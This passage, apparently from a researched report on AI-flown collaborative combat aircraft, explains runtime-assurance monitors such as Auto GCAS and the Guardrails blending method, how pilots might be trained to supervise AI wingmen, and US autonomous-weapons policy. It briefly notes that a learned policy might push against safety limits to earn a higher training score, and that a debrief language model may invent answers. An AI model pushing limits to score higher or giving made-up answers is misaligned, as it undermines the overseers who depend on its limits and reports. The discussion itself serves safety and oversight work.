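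High trust also carries a risk. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would. Tucker Hamilton, a test pilot who directed the F-35 test force, told AFRL that pilots must not treat the system as "a crutch" and should fly as if it weren't there. By the third year of Lyons's study, pilots were using the arrows while strafing (diving to fire the gun at ground targets). That may be a sensible use of good information, but it is close to what Lyons and colleagues had warned about earlier.

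### How far does the precedent carry?

Auto GCAS responds only to where the jet is going, so it already protects the jet without detecting whether the pilot is unconscious, confused or staring at a target. Although it contains no machine learning and performs only one function, it could in principle protect a jet flown by a neural network in the same way.

There are three reasons for caution. First, the ground doesn't move and a stored map can include nearly all of it, whereas other aircraft move quickly and sometimes manoeuvre to deceive. Second, climbing nearly always ends the danger of hitting the ground, but climbing away from one jet may bring another into the path. Third, a human pilot very rarely flies towards the ground by mistake, so the system can go years without intervening. A learned policy might reach its limits several times in one fight if doing so earned a higher score in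 training. A last-second 5 g pull is acceptable as a rare rescue but would be miserable, and possibly dangerous, as a routine part of flying.

The pilots in Lyons's study also came to trust the rescue system and its one manoeuvre. Their experience suggests that pilots could learn to trust a similar limit on an AI-flown jet, but it gives no reason to think they would, or should, trust the AI operating within that limit.

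### Watching the controller from outside

Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. A separate, simpler system called the monitor watches the main controller in flight and overrides it before it breaks a set limit. Hobbs and Li consider this the most likely way to certify neural-network controllers in the near term, because nobody can yet prove enough about the networks themselves.

A monitor can intervene in different ways. Auto GCAS completely replaces the pilot's commands for a few seconds. A filter changes the commands as little as it can. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Guardrails that mixes the pilot's commands with safe ones, giving the safe ones more weight as the jet nears a limit.

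Guardrails starts with a safety function, h(x), where x is the aircraft's state, including its position, its attitude and how hard it is turning. h(x) is positive when the aircraft is within the limit and negative when the aircraft has broken the limit. For an altitude floor, h(x) is the height above the floor. For several limits at once, h(x) is the smallest of their separate values, so breaking any one limit makes it negative.

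Checking the safety limit h(x) alone gives a warning too late. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a wingman that is still at a permitted distance from the lead but closing so fast that no control input can keep it from breaking the limit.

Guardrails therefore also needs a backup manoeuvre, which engineers choose in advance. Many times during a flight, the software predicts what would happen if the aircraft began that manoeuvre now. It finds the lowest value that h would reach along the way, and checks that the manoeuvre would finish in a condition the aircraft can safely hold. Singletary and colleagues write the result as:

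h_I(x) = min { lowest h along the backup path, h_b at the end of it }

The term h_b is positive if the aircraft ends in that safe condition. Recovery is still possible as long as h_I(x) is zero or more, and Guardrails keeps the aircraft in the states where this holds.

It does this by blending two commands:

u = (1 − λ) · desired + λ · backup

The desired command comes from the pilot or the AI, and λ is a number from 0 to 1. Singletary and colleagues set λ = e^(−β·h_I), where β determines how early the system starts to intervene. When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot or AI flies it. When h_I reaches zero, λ is 1 and the aircraft follows only the backup command.

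### An altitude floor in numbers

Suppose that a learned policy is flying a jet with a floor of 1,000 metres. The jet is descending at 60 metres per second, and the policy keeps asking for 1 g, which roughly continues the descent. The backup manoeuvre is a 3 g pull-up. (In the real tests it was a level turn, but a pull-up is easier to work out by hand.)

Assume that the jet takes one second to respond, during which it loses 60 metres. The pull then gives it an upward acceleration of about 20 metres per second squared after gravity. Stopping the descent takes another 60² ÷ (2 × 20) = 90 metres, so the recovery uses 150 metres in all. With β at 0.01 per metre, the blend works out as follows:

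| Height | h(x) | Lowest point of the recovery | h_I(x) | λ | Pull the jet receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 m | 400 m | 1,250 m | 250 m | 0.08 | 1.2 g |
| 1,250 m | 250 m | 1,100 m | 100 m | 0.37 | 1.7 g |
| 1,200 m | 200 m | 1,050 m | 50 m | 0.61 | 2.2 g |
| 1,150 m | 150 m | 1,000 m | 0 m | 1 | 3 g |

Each row assumes the jet is still descending at 60 metres per second. In flight, the gentle pull in the top row would slow the descent, so the jet would probably never reach the conditions in the bottom row.

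Suppose a jet at 1,400 metres is descending twice as fast. It is still 400 metres above the floor, so h(x) is the same as in the first row. But the recovery would take 120 + 360 = 480 metres, so the jet would drop 80 metres below the floor. If Guardrails had been running from the start, it would have prevented this by taking full control at or above 1,480 metres.

The guarantee comes from the last row. Once h_I reaches zero, the desired command has no weight, and the jet follows a path that the software has already found to be safe. This holds whether the desired command came from a careful pilot, a neural network or a broken one, so the approach suits a policy nobody can interpret. The proof assumes that small changes in the aircraft's state cause only modest changes in the desired command. A policy that switches between several networks might not meet that condition, so engineers would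 have to check it.

### Fourteen attempts on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. It completed all 14 test points over five flights, and in many of them the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human flew the jet in every test, although the method is also meant for AI pilots.

The first test limited the force on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick. In the next, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The jet stayed between them, and the pilot kept at least partial control throughout. In the geofence test, Guardrails turned the jet to fly alongside an invisible wall around a block of airspace. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the wall, but couldn't. The hardest tests combined all three kinds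 of limit, and in one the pilot repeatedly tried to break them over ten minutes.

"All passed" needs qualification. The measured force exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded less neatly than the simplified model predicted. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the jet bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but chose not to. Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far from the floor, whereas the designers of Auto GCAS went to great trouble to keep it from intervening early.

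A failure rate as high as 19% would still be plausible after fourteen successes in a row, by the same calculation as for the flight tests. The successes deserve more weight than this calculation gives them because the pilot was trying to make the system fail. However, Singletary runs a company that develops such systems, and the floor was thousands of feet above the real ground, so nobody's safety depended on the system.

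How a learned policy would behave in the pilot's place is an open question. A human pilot pushes against a limit forcefully but fairly slowly, while a policy may change its commands fifty times a second. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can also run the monitor during training, to keep the agent safe while it explores. An agent trained this way may never have hit the floor, and could come to rely on the monitor much as Hamilton feared pilots would rely on Auto GCAS.

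### Safety rules with an AI aboard

In April 2026, the HAVE HOLIDAYS project tested several technologies on the X-62A. Kohler reported that they included an AI agent from a company outside the main contractors and "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits that their users set. The Air Force made the project public on 4 August, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

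The official account doesn't describe the rules or give any results for them, so it is unclear whether the rules used the Guardrails method, whether the agent was flying when the team tested them, and how often the agent approached a limit. The project suggests that the Air Force takes the idea seriously, but it adds very little public evidence that the rules work.

### An easier thing to test

The best argument for runtime assurance is that it reduces the testing needed to show that a jet is safe. Suppose a learned policy heads for the ground on one flight in 100, and the monitor fails to stop it once in 1,000 attempts. If the two failures are independent, the jet crashes on one flight in 100,000. Proving that rate directly would take about 300,000 flights without a crash. Showing that the monitor fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 interventions without a failure. Testers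 can trigger these deliberately, several times per flight and many more times in a simulator with the real flight computer.

The same monitor can also stay in place and build up a long record while the mission software it watches keeps changing. Testers would still need to check that each new version doesn't approach the limits in a way they hadn't tested.

The monitor's protection depends on its independence from the policy. Hobbs and colleagues stress that runtime assurance should be completely separate from the main controller, but the two may still share sensors. Suppose that 5% of the policy's dangerous errors come from false position data, and that the same data causes the monitor to miss them. Those cases alone would cause a crash on one flight in 2,000, which is 50 times the rate in the first calculation. A second source of position data would then improve safety more than a more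 sophisticated monitor would.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The mathematics applies to a model of the aircraft, and the one behind Guardrails treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind, and assumes that the jet always travels exactly where its nose points. That model was good enough for 14 tests, apart from the small excesses in force and some rapid losses of speed. In the worked example, a heavily loaded jet that managed only 2.5 g rather than 3 would need 180 metres to recover instead of 150, and would drop 30 metres below the floor. The jet must also be able to carry out the backup manoeuvre, so a monitor can't rescue it by sending commands through a faulty autopilot like the one that crashed a YFQ-42A.

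Avoiding other aircraft is a harder problem. The 2024 flights didn't include collision avoidance with other jets, which Singletary and colleagues list as future work. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) combined collision avoidance with a geofence in simulation. However, their guarantee did not formally account for limits on how hard an aircraft can turn or accelerate. They tuned the system to keep its commands reasonable, but the guarantee is of little use in an emergency if it depends on a turn the aircraft cannot make.

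Hobbs and colleagues analysed a hypothetical first test with a real lead aircraft, in which a neural network joins a crewed jet in formation while a monitor prevents collisions. The test would require the lead to stay close to a planned manoeuvre, in daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic nearby except a photo aircraft at a safe distance. A safety pilot would sit in the wingman as the last line of defence. These conditions are sensible for an experiment, but in combat the lead may turn without warning at night among dozens of aircraft, and a CCA has no seat for a safety pilot.

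Limits can also conflict. If a CCA is just above its floor with the lead directly above it, climbing risks a collision and descending breaks the floor. A turn might solve the problem, unless a geofence or another jet is on that side. When every backup path breaks some limit, h_I is negative and the guarantee no longer applies. Guardrails should keep a jet from flying itself into that position, but the lead could put it there by descending. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which limit the jet should break. Breaking the floor is an easy choice if it is only a line on a map, but a harder one if it is a mountain.

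### The price of a wide margin

Engineers can deal with much of this uncertainty by widening the margins. Suppose a CCA's monitor needs three seconds to complete its escape from a possible collision. If the lead promises never to accelerate sideways at more than about 2 g, it can end up roughly 90 metres from its predicted position in that time. If it might turn at 6 g, it can end up about 270 metres away. To allow for the harder turn, the monitor must keep the CCA about 180 metres further away throughout the mission, even if the lead flies straight for most of it.

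This does little harm in training. In combat, an enemy can exploit any limit they know about, for instance by diving below the CCA's floor to escape. A monitor could also block a turn needed to dodge a missile. Suppose a high floor prevents a crash in one fight out of 5,000 but lets the enemy win one extra fight in 1,000. Keeping that floor in wartime would lose more aircraft than it saved, though it would be well worth having in peacetime.

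The limits should therefore be adjustable, and Hobbs and Li include variable risk tolerance among the design principles they draw from Auto GCAS. But a lead who wrongly thinks a CCA still has its peacetime margins may fly much closer to it than is safe, so the crew always needs to know the current settings. Some limits probably shouldn't change much even in war, such as the minimum distance from a friendly crewed aircraft, because few tactics are worth colliding with one.

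### Obeying every limit and still being wrong

A monitor works with quantities it can measure and predict, such as height, distance and force, but it cannot measure whether an aircraft is hostile. Engineers could define h(x) as a classifier's confidence that the target is an enemy, minus some threshold, but the formula would be only as reliable as the classifier. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado also had a clear rule for identifying threats, and the friendly jet fitted that rule as it descended.

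Staying within safety limits also doesn't make a tactic wise. A CCA could search an empty patch of sky without breaching any limit, so the monitor would not intervene.

A lead can therefore plan by working out the worst thing a CCA could do without breaking any of its limits. For an unarmed jet patrolling 40 kilometres away, that may be wasting its fuel and leaving a gap in the search. For a jet that the lead is counting on to stop an incoming attacker, it could be flying safely in the wrong direction.

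## What would pilots, and trainees above all, have to learn?

Planning around the worst thing a CCA could do within its limits takes judgement that fighter pilots build over years as wingmen, under leads who correct them after every flight. They would also have to learn to supervise an aircraft that can't answer questions and whose behaviour may change with the next software update.

### From wingman to flight lead

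On early formation flights, a student's main job is to stay safely beside another aircraft and learn what the correct position looks like from the cockpit, which pilots call the sight picture. A U.S. Naval Institute article describes the lead aircraft at this stage as a stable platform for practice. After joining a squadron, a pilot usually flies as a wingman for a year or more before training to lead a pair, and later a group of four.

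Much of the training is learning shared standards. A squadron writes down how its pilots do routine things, such as how far apart they fly and how much fuel they keep for the trip home. A wingman can then join a lead they have never met and already know most of what the lead expects. The briefing before a flight can concentrate on what is different that day, including what each pilot will do if the plan fails. The lead can ask, "What will you do if you lose sight of me in the turn?" and learn from any hesitation in the wingman's answer.

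Pilots use fixed phrases in the air because ordinary sentences take too long. "Visual" means the speaker can see the friendly aircraft, and "blind" means they can't. "Knock it off" stops a practice fight at once, and even the most junior pilot may call it. Good teammates also know when to keep quiet. In Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*, Maj. Gen. Cain Baker recalls that a scout helicopter crew ahead of him "was not calling me every two seconds", because it knew how to manoeuvre and what he needed. He wants drones to work the same way.

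After landing, the pilots debrief, often for longer than they flew. They replay the recordings, find where the flight went wrong and work back to the cause. If a wingman turned late and lost the lead, the wingman may not have seen the lead turn, may have thought the plan was to hold position, or may have reacted in time but turned too gently. The recording could look much the same in each case, so the lead asks the wingman which it was. The answer determines whether the wingman needs to look more often, relearn the standard or practise the turn.

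### A wingman who can't answer

Each of these practices relies on a person's ability to explain themselves or to apply a rule sensibly to a new case.

| What pilots do now | What it assumes about the wingman | A possible replacement for a CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Follow squadron standards | They will apply the rules sensibly to cases nobody wrote down | Limits that the software can't break, and tests of unusual cases |
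| Ask "what if" questions in the briefing | They can describe what they would do | Simulator runs of each question, using the version that will fly |
| Use fixed radio phrases | They know when they have a problem | Automatic reports of faults, lost tracks and the current fallback |
| Trace errors to causes in the debrief | They can say what they saw and thought | Recorded data, and replays with one thing changed |
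| Promote wingmen who show good judgement | Judgement in one task carries over to others | Approval for one task at a time |

Agreed conduct is the easiest part to replace. Maj. Gen. Scott Jobe said in The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* that a pilot can tell a drone to "fly formation off me", with the parameters already set. A CCA may follow such a standard better than a tired junior pilot.

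A simulator can even improve on asking a human wingman "what if", because it shows what the software does in a given situation, whereas a wingman may promise to climb and then descend. But it covers only the situations somebody thought to test, and a lead can't ask the CCA about a new one while walking to the aircraft.

Radio communication is a harder problem. A human wingman who loses sight of the lead knows it and calls "blind," but a learned policy has no built-in way to report trouble, so engineers would have to build a separate detector for each kind of trouble. Trainees may also sense that something is wrong long before they can say what, so they need an equivalent of the "knock it off" call that puts every collaborative combat aircraft onto a safe, known path.

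### Debriefing the data

A lead learns most about a wingman in the debrief, and engineers are already trying to adapt it for AI wingmen. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, has built a tool called ARCADE that answers pilots' questions about the mission plan and flight data. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, says pilots can query the data as if the CCA's pilot were sitting in the room. They could find the same answers in the raw data, but a debrief may involve dozens of questions, so the tool could save a lot of time.

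ARCADE uses the same kind of language model as public chatbots, which sometimes invent plausible answers. Andrew Heier, who leads the project, acknowledges that ARCADE has this problem too, and that the language of commercial models differs from that of Air Force pilots. The laboratory has given a prototype to an Air Force unit for testing but hasn't published an error rate. Even a low rate might leave mistakes in many debriefs. If each answer independently has a 98% chance of being right, a debrief with 36 questions has about a 52% chance of containing at least one wrong answer. Pilots therefore need to see the data behind each answer.

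An event that came just before an action didn't necessarily cause it. A wingman who says "I thought you had turned" is reporting a memory, which may be wrong but is at least evidence of what they were thinking. ARCADE didn't fly the jet, so it has no such memory to report. If a pilot asks why a CCA turned left, the tool might find that a new radar contact appeared two seconds earlier, which could be a coincidence.

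The squadron can check by replaying the flight in a simulator without the radar contact. If the CCA still turns, the contact wasn't necessary for the turn. ARCADE would be most useful for suggesting causes. The squadron could then test the important ones with replays, provided the aircraft had recorded everything its software received.

### The trainee's problem

An experienced pilot who sees a jet roll upside down at low altitude can often tell at once whether it has room to recover, because they have flown similar manoeuvres hundreds of times. Trainees lack that experience and are still learning what a pilot needs to know to judge an AI's manoeuvre: how much height a pull takes, how quickly the jet is losing speed and what the opponent could do next.

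Unfamiliar tactics make an agent harder to judge. In the HAVE REMY tests, an agent went left by banking right and pushing, which was strange but not necessarily wrong. A trainee who knows only the standard method has little basis for telling an odd manoeuvre that works from one that will fly the aircraft into the ground.

Trainees who let the AI fly may also be slower to develop the judgement they need to supervise it. As a rough illustration, suppose that every doubling of practice cuts a pilot's errors by 20%. A trainee who let the software fly half of 300 practice fights would then make 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many errors as one who flew all 300. The 20% figure is invented, and the trainee would learn something by watching. But the extra errors would matter most when the software failed and the trainee had to take over. Experienced pilots face a similar problem, because skills fade without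 use.

This concern applies most directly to software that flies the pilot's own jet. With CCA, trainees still fly, but they may lose some of the flights as wingmen that prepare them to lead. Suppose a squadron flies ten pairs a day, with a junior pilot as the wingman in each. If CCA replaced the human wingmen in half of those pairs, junior pilots would get five such flights a day, but the squadron would still need ten leads. Future leads would then take twice as long to get the same experience unless the squadron added flights for them.

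The current US plan would avoid that shortage by giving every crewed jet two CCA, but this may create another problem, because a new wingman would have to supervise two uncrewed jets while still learning to stay in formation. Squadrons would be safer letting only qualified leads direct CCA at first. Pilots should also have to show that they can fly a type of manoeuvre before supervising software that flies it, and then fly it regularly without help.

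### When novices step in

The most direct evidence on novice supervisors comes from a study of ground robots. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Participants could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see whether the intervention had helped.

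Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other groups, and the robot did not explore significantly more ground with their help than it did alone. Intermediate and expert participants did better than both the novices and the unaided robot. They tended to give the robot time to solve its own problem, and experts were better at steering it away from places where it would get stuck.

Novices didn't seem to know that they were doing worse. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experts 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. The intermediates may have learned enough to notice what they didn't know. An air force therefore shouldn't use a trainee's confidence as a sign that they are ready.

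The comparison with fighter pilots is limited because the study had only five experts, and their expertise was in robotics, AI or the simulator. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the value of knowing the machine than for the value of being able to do its job. Someone with 2,000 hours in an F-16 might still be a novice at supervising a learned policy.

A jet also keeps moving, unlike a stuck robot, which stays put until someone helps it. A pilot can sensibly wait to see whether a CCA corrects itself when it is 40 kilometres away, but waiting is dangerous at 300 metres. Trainees would need to learn how long they can safely wait at each distance, and to break away first in close formation even if that sometimes interrupts a good manoeuvre.

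Most of Jiang and colleagues' participants, especially the novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. A trainee would probably want the same from a CCA, but a CCA can ask for help only with problems its software detects. A trainee who has learned to wait for a request may miss the problems it doesn't detect. It is also unclear how well the trust experiments apply to trainees, because the thirteen pilots who distinguished a faulty simulated CCA from good ones were all experienced.

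### Forty-five minutes of practice

Training can improve parts of this job quickly. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 French military aircrew with an average age of about 24. Each flew a 15-minute route close to the ground in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds, a picture of a target appeared in the cockpit with a statement about its position relative to another object. The participant had up to ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct.

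After the first flight, 18 participants practised on an ordinary computer for 45 minutes. They judged 160 statements. After each one, they saw whether they had been right, along with a compass to help them understand the picture. The other 22 did no extra practice. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

| Group | Errors before | Errors after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
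| Extra practice | 48% | 25% | 7.5 s | 6.0 s |
| No extra practice | 51% | 43% | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |

Half of the statements were false, so guessing would have given an error rate of about 50%. Before practising, the participants therefore did no better than chance while also flying the aircraft. The practice group's error rate fell by 23 percentage points, compared with eight in the other group, which suggests that the training itself accounted for about 15 points of the drop. Reported workload fell by similar amounts in both groups, so training may make people much better at a task without making it feel easier.

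The method also took little time. At ten statements per flight, 160 statements would have taken 16 flights and four hours in the air. But an error rate of 25% is far too high for approving targets, and a test one day later doesn't show whether the skill lasts. Because the other group did nothing in between, the experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more examples. Checking a statement against a picture is also much simpler than judging whether a jet is turning for a good reason.

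A training course for judging manoeuvres could similarly use hundreds of short clips of good and bad manoeuvres, with an explanation after each. The course would need to include many faults because pilots would rarely see them in flight. A pilot who flew 100 times a year with software that failed once in 200 flights would see one failure every two years on average. But too many faults could make trainees too suspicious of the software.

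Suppose a jet makes an odd turn in 90% of flights with a fault and 10% of flights without one. If half of the training clips contain a fault, an odd turn means a fault 90% of the time. If only 2% of real flights contain one, the same turn means a fault only about 16% of the time (0.018 ÷ 0.116). A pilot who learned from the clips to override the jet after every odd turn would be overriding a working jet about five times out of six. Instructors could use fault-filled clips to teach recognition, then move trainees to long simulated missions in which faults are rare.

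### A document or a practice flight?

Pilots also have to get to know the particular AI they will fly with. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this. Sixty people from a university, nearly all regular video-game players, each flew one simulated aircraft while software flew another. Each pair had four minutes to identify targets on a map. They could earn more points by flying close enough to identify the targets' weapons, but risked damage.

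One group read a six-page model card that described how the software made decisions and what it was good and bad at. Another group flew a practice round with the software, while the control group learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then flew four rounds.

Average scores barely differed, at 1,287 points for the readers, 1,295 for the practice group and 1,275 for the control group. The software's aircraft was tougher than the participant's, and both the readers and the practice group were quicker than the control group to give it the dangerous work. Readers adopted this tactic fastest and then tended to stick to it, although participants had to take some risk themselves to get the highest scores. Readers also controlled the software more directly. The practice group was more willing to let it choose its own targets, but understood less about how it made those choices.

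Neither method taught people to predict the software well. After the four rounds, Bowers and colleagues asked participants whether it would fly to a single nearby target or a distant cluster. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The correct answer came from 60% of readers, 47% of the practice group and 45% of the control group. The software followed hand-written rules and normally chose the nearest valid target, so it should have been much easier to predict than a learned policy.

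Seven participants gave the software so many detailed orders that they neglected their own aircraft, and some failed a round. A trainee lead who doesn't trust a CCA could easily do the same, with worse consequences. Instructors could watch for this in a simulator by recording how long the trainee goes without checking their own height, fuel and surroundings.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and free experimentation. A squadron's document should be short and focus on the software's strengths and weaknesses and how it chooses its actions. Participants in the study found the exact formulas too complicated to use during the game. Eight readers also needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read, so a CCA pilot should get that practice in a simulator.

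### Who is learning now

The US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group formed at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, is doing most of the practical learning about CCA. It is also testing ARCADE. Its job is to let the people who will use the aircraft work out tactics before the design is finished, an approach the Air Force calls "operator-driven experimentation" in Defense Daily's *Air Combat Command’s EOU Tests Anduril’s YFQ-44A*.

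In July 2026, the unit took YFQ-44As to Creech Air Force Base for a several-day exercise. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026), its members practised refuelling the jets, loading them with inert missiles and relaunching them, and the jets flew alongside crewed aircraft. Lt. Col. Jensen, the unit's commander, said in MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* that the aim was to keep learning outside a traditional test environment.

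A larger test has just begun. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two CCA of each type flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida in early December to join Emerald Flag, an exercise involving many kinds of aircraft. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, expects small steps like this to build trust and answer practical questions, such as whether the button for marking a target works.

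Pilots will depend on simulators, though, to fly large numbers of practice missions. The US Navy's Joint Simulation Environment puts pilots in replica cockpits, where they can fly more missions in a week than on an outdoor range in a year, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics*. At the conference Trevithick covered, Lt. Gen. Cropsey said crews should make their mistakes in simulation, before anyone's life is at stake.

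Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall also calls simulators with people in the cockpit the best tool for learning to use CCA. In Military Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026), Kendall says that in these exercises, pilots with CCA beat those without them by a wide margin and lose no crewed fighters. These results are a good reason to develop the tactics, but they are much weaker evidence that pilots can supervise real CCA, which may turn early, lose their links or misread their sensors in ways the simulated ones don't.

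In a simulator, AI can play either the enemy or the wingman. Selmonaj and colleagues connected learned agents to a defence simulator in which people can fly with or against them. Each agent can switch between attacking, manoeuvring for position and fleeing, so a trainee can't just memorise one routine. An instructor still has to check that the agents aren't winning through a quirk of the simulator, because a trainee might otherwise learn to defend against something no real aircraft can do.

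Some pilots are learning by helping to build the software. Students at the Test Pilot School helped shape the AI's training for HAVE REMY and gave feedback on it, according to SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'*. A pilot who has seen a change in the AI's training produce an odd manoeuvre should be better at recognising one later. But these students are already experienced aviators and engineers, and most squadron pilots will first use the software after others have finished training it.

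The research is also running late for the newest pilots. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a US National Academies research timetable that places work on training people to have accurate expectations of autonomous teammates in years six to ten. Counting from 2021, that means 2027 to 2031, about when the first CCA should enter service.

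### A manual for directing AI aircraft

Air Combat Command, which prepares US fighter units for war, has drafted three volumes of flying manuals for CCA, according to Search, a major who has reviewed them. While flying a CCA test, Search found that a single keystroke changed the job from pilot to something like a dog handler, and thinks no manual teaches the second job.

Search proposes an "agent manual" that would apply to every aircraft using the same kind of software. The Air Force already has manuals that cover one type of mission across many aircraft, such as flight testing or moving patients by air. If an agent on one type of CCA began cutting the corners of its patrol area, one change to the shared manual could warn the pilots who work with all the others.

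The manual would rate tasks by how hard they are for the software, using measured probabilities where possible. A trainee would learn to compare the day's conditions with those in the agent's training, rather than asking whether the mission seems easy. The rating would also depend on how much attention the pilot can spare. Search gives the example of a pilot who, while rushing to intercept an enemy, may be able to give a CCA only one order every five minutes.

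Suppose that a CCA needs a correction about every 30 minutes when patrolling a rectangle, but every four minutes when patrolling a five-sided area. A busy pilot who can correct the jet only about every five minutes could manage the rectangle but not the five-sided area. An operator on the ground who can respond within seconds could approve either patrol. The manual's answer for the same aircraft and task would therefore depend on who was directing it.

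This is a better basis for teaching than telling pilots to "expect the unexpected", which Search rejects as too vague. Its weakness is that the figures for jamming or deception will be rough guesses until CCA have flown in such conditions, though simulators can supply plenty of figures for ordinary patrols. A printed 97% could make a trainee more confident than the evidence justifies, so the manual should include how each number was measured and leave a blank where the number is unknown.

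### Flying together from the start

Some naval aviators want the learning to begin much earlier. The article from the U.S. Naval Institute proposes building trust by flying together, from flight school to front-line squadrons. An uncrewed aircraft could replace the lead aircraft on a student's first formation flights, either flying a fixed circuit or taking orders from an instructor in the student's back seat. This might save instructors' time and flying hours, and students would get used to uncrewed aircraft early.

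It makes sense to replace the lead first, because a lead who flies a steady path is the easiest teammate for software to imitate. But a student who spends months flying beside an aircraft on a fixed circuit may conclude that uncrewed jets always behave predictably, and still believe this when they join a squadron whose CCA use a learned policy. Familiarity leads to calibrated trust only if students also see the aircraft perform badly. Instructors could arrange this safely by having it drift out of position at a generous distance, without telling the student beforehand which flight this would happen on.

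The article also recommends specialists who would represent the AI in each unit. Some would correct its software, some would explain its decisions to aircrew, and others would check that it stayed within the rules and approve new versions before use. A specialist could help a trainee more than a display could, because the trainee can ask the specialist follow-up questions in the debrief. The specialist would also be the natural person to announce changes to the AI.

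### When a wingman changes overnight

Human wingmen usually change slowly and in ways their leads can follow. A learned policy can change between two flights, which makes it difficult for pilots to learn how it behaves. Kendall, who flew in an AI-controlled F-16, told Military Times that its testers gathered data in the air, ran a million simulations overnight to adjust the software, and flew again the next day.

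Retraining a CCA can change behavior that nobody meant to change. One retrained to dodge missiles better, for example, may also start to turn earlier on patrol. A pilot who had learned from the old version that an early turn meant a fault would now be wrong, and might do worse than someone who had never flown with it.

Whether pilots can keep up depends on how often the software changes. Suppose a pilot flies with a CCA twice a week and needs five flights to learn how a new version behaves. If an update arrives every two weeks, the pilot gets four flights with each version and never finishes learning any. If updates arrive every 13 weeks, the pilot gets 26 flights per version and spends five of them, or 19%, relearning. Test units can reasonably change software every night because studying the changes is their job. Ordinary squadrons, and training squadrons especially, should get fewer, larger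 updates, with exceptions for urgent safety fixes.

Engineers can also reduce how much pilots have to relearn. Before releasing a new version, they can run it and the old one through the same thousand patrols and find the moments where the two differ most. Pilots could then watch the ten biggest differences in the simulator before flying with the new version. This would be more useful than a note that the update "improves defensive performance", because a lead couldn't tell from the note where to expect the jet.

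Some behaviour should stay the same across updates unless pilots have agreed to a change and practised it. That includes the minimum distance from crewed aircraft, the response to "knock it off" and the fallback for a lost link. A lead can cope with a wingman who comes back from a course with new tactics, as long as the wingman still turns the agreed way when the radio fails. Every CCA in a formation should run the same software version, or the display should mark the ones that don't. Otherwise a trainee could learn how one CCA behaves and wrongly expect the same from another.

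## Who decides to fire, and who answers for a fatal mistake?

A lead who knows how a CCA flies still needs to know who may order it to fire. The US Air Force has said a person will decide on every weapon release. That person could be the lead or a battle manager far from the fight, and could have a minute to decide or only a few seconds.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. According to Lawfare, it sets out when a weapon needs extra review. It doesn't ban any type of weapon, though people often think it does.

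Under the directive, developers must design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", an ambiguity that Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised. The directive also doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A commander's judgment about where and when to use a weapon might satisfy its wording.

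Other requirements are more specific. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from a person. Lawyers must review it, and the services must certify that its operators understand its limits. Testers must also check that later software changes haven't weakened critical safety features.

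The directive calls for technologies that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which is a hard requirement for a learned policy to meet. Engineers can give an auditor a record of everything a neural network received and did, but they can't fully explain its choices. The word "appropriate" also qualifies this requirement, so officials could accept records and test results instead of a full explanation.

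The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public one. Senator Ruben Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could cause friendly fire, and that an enemy might provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

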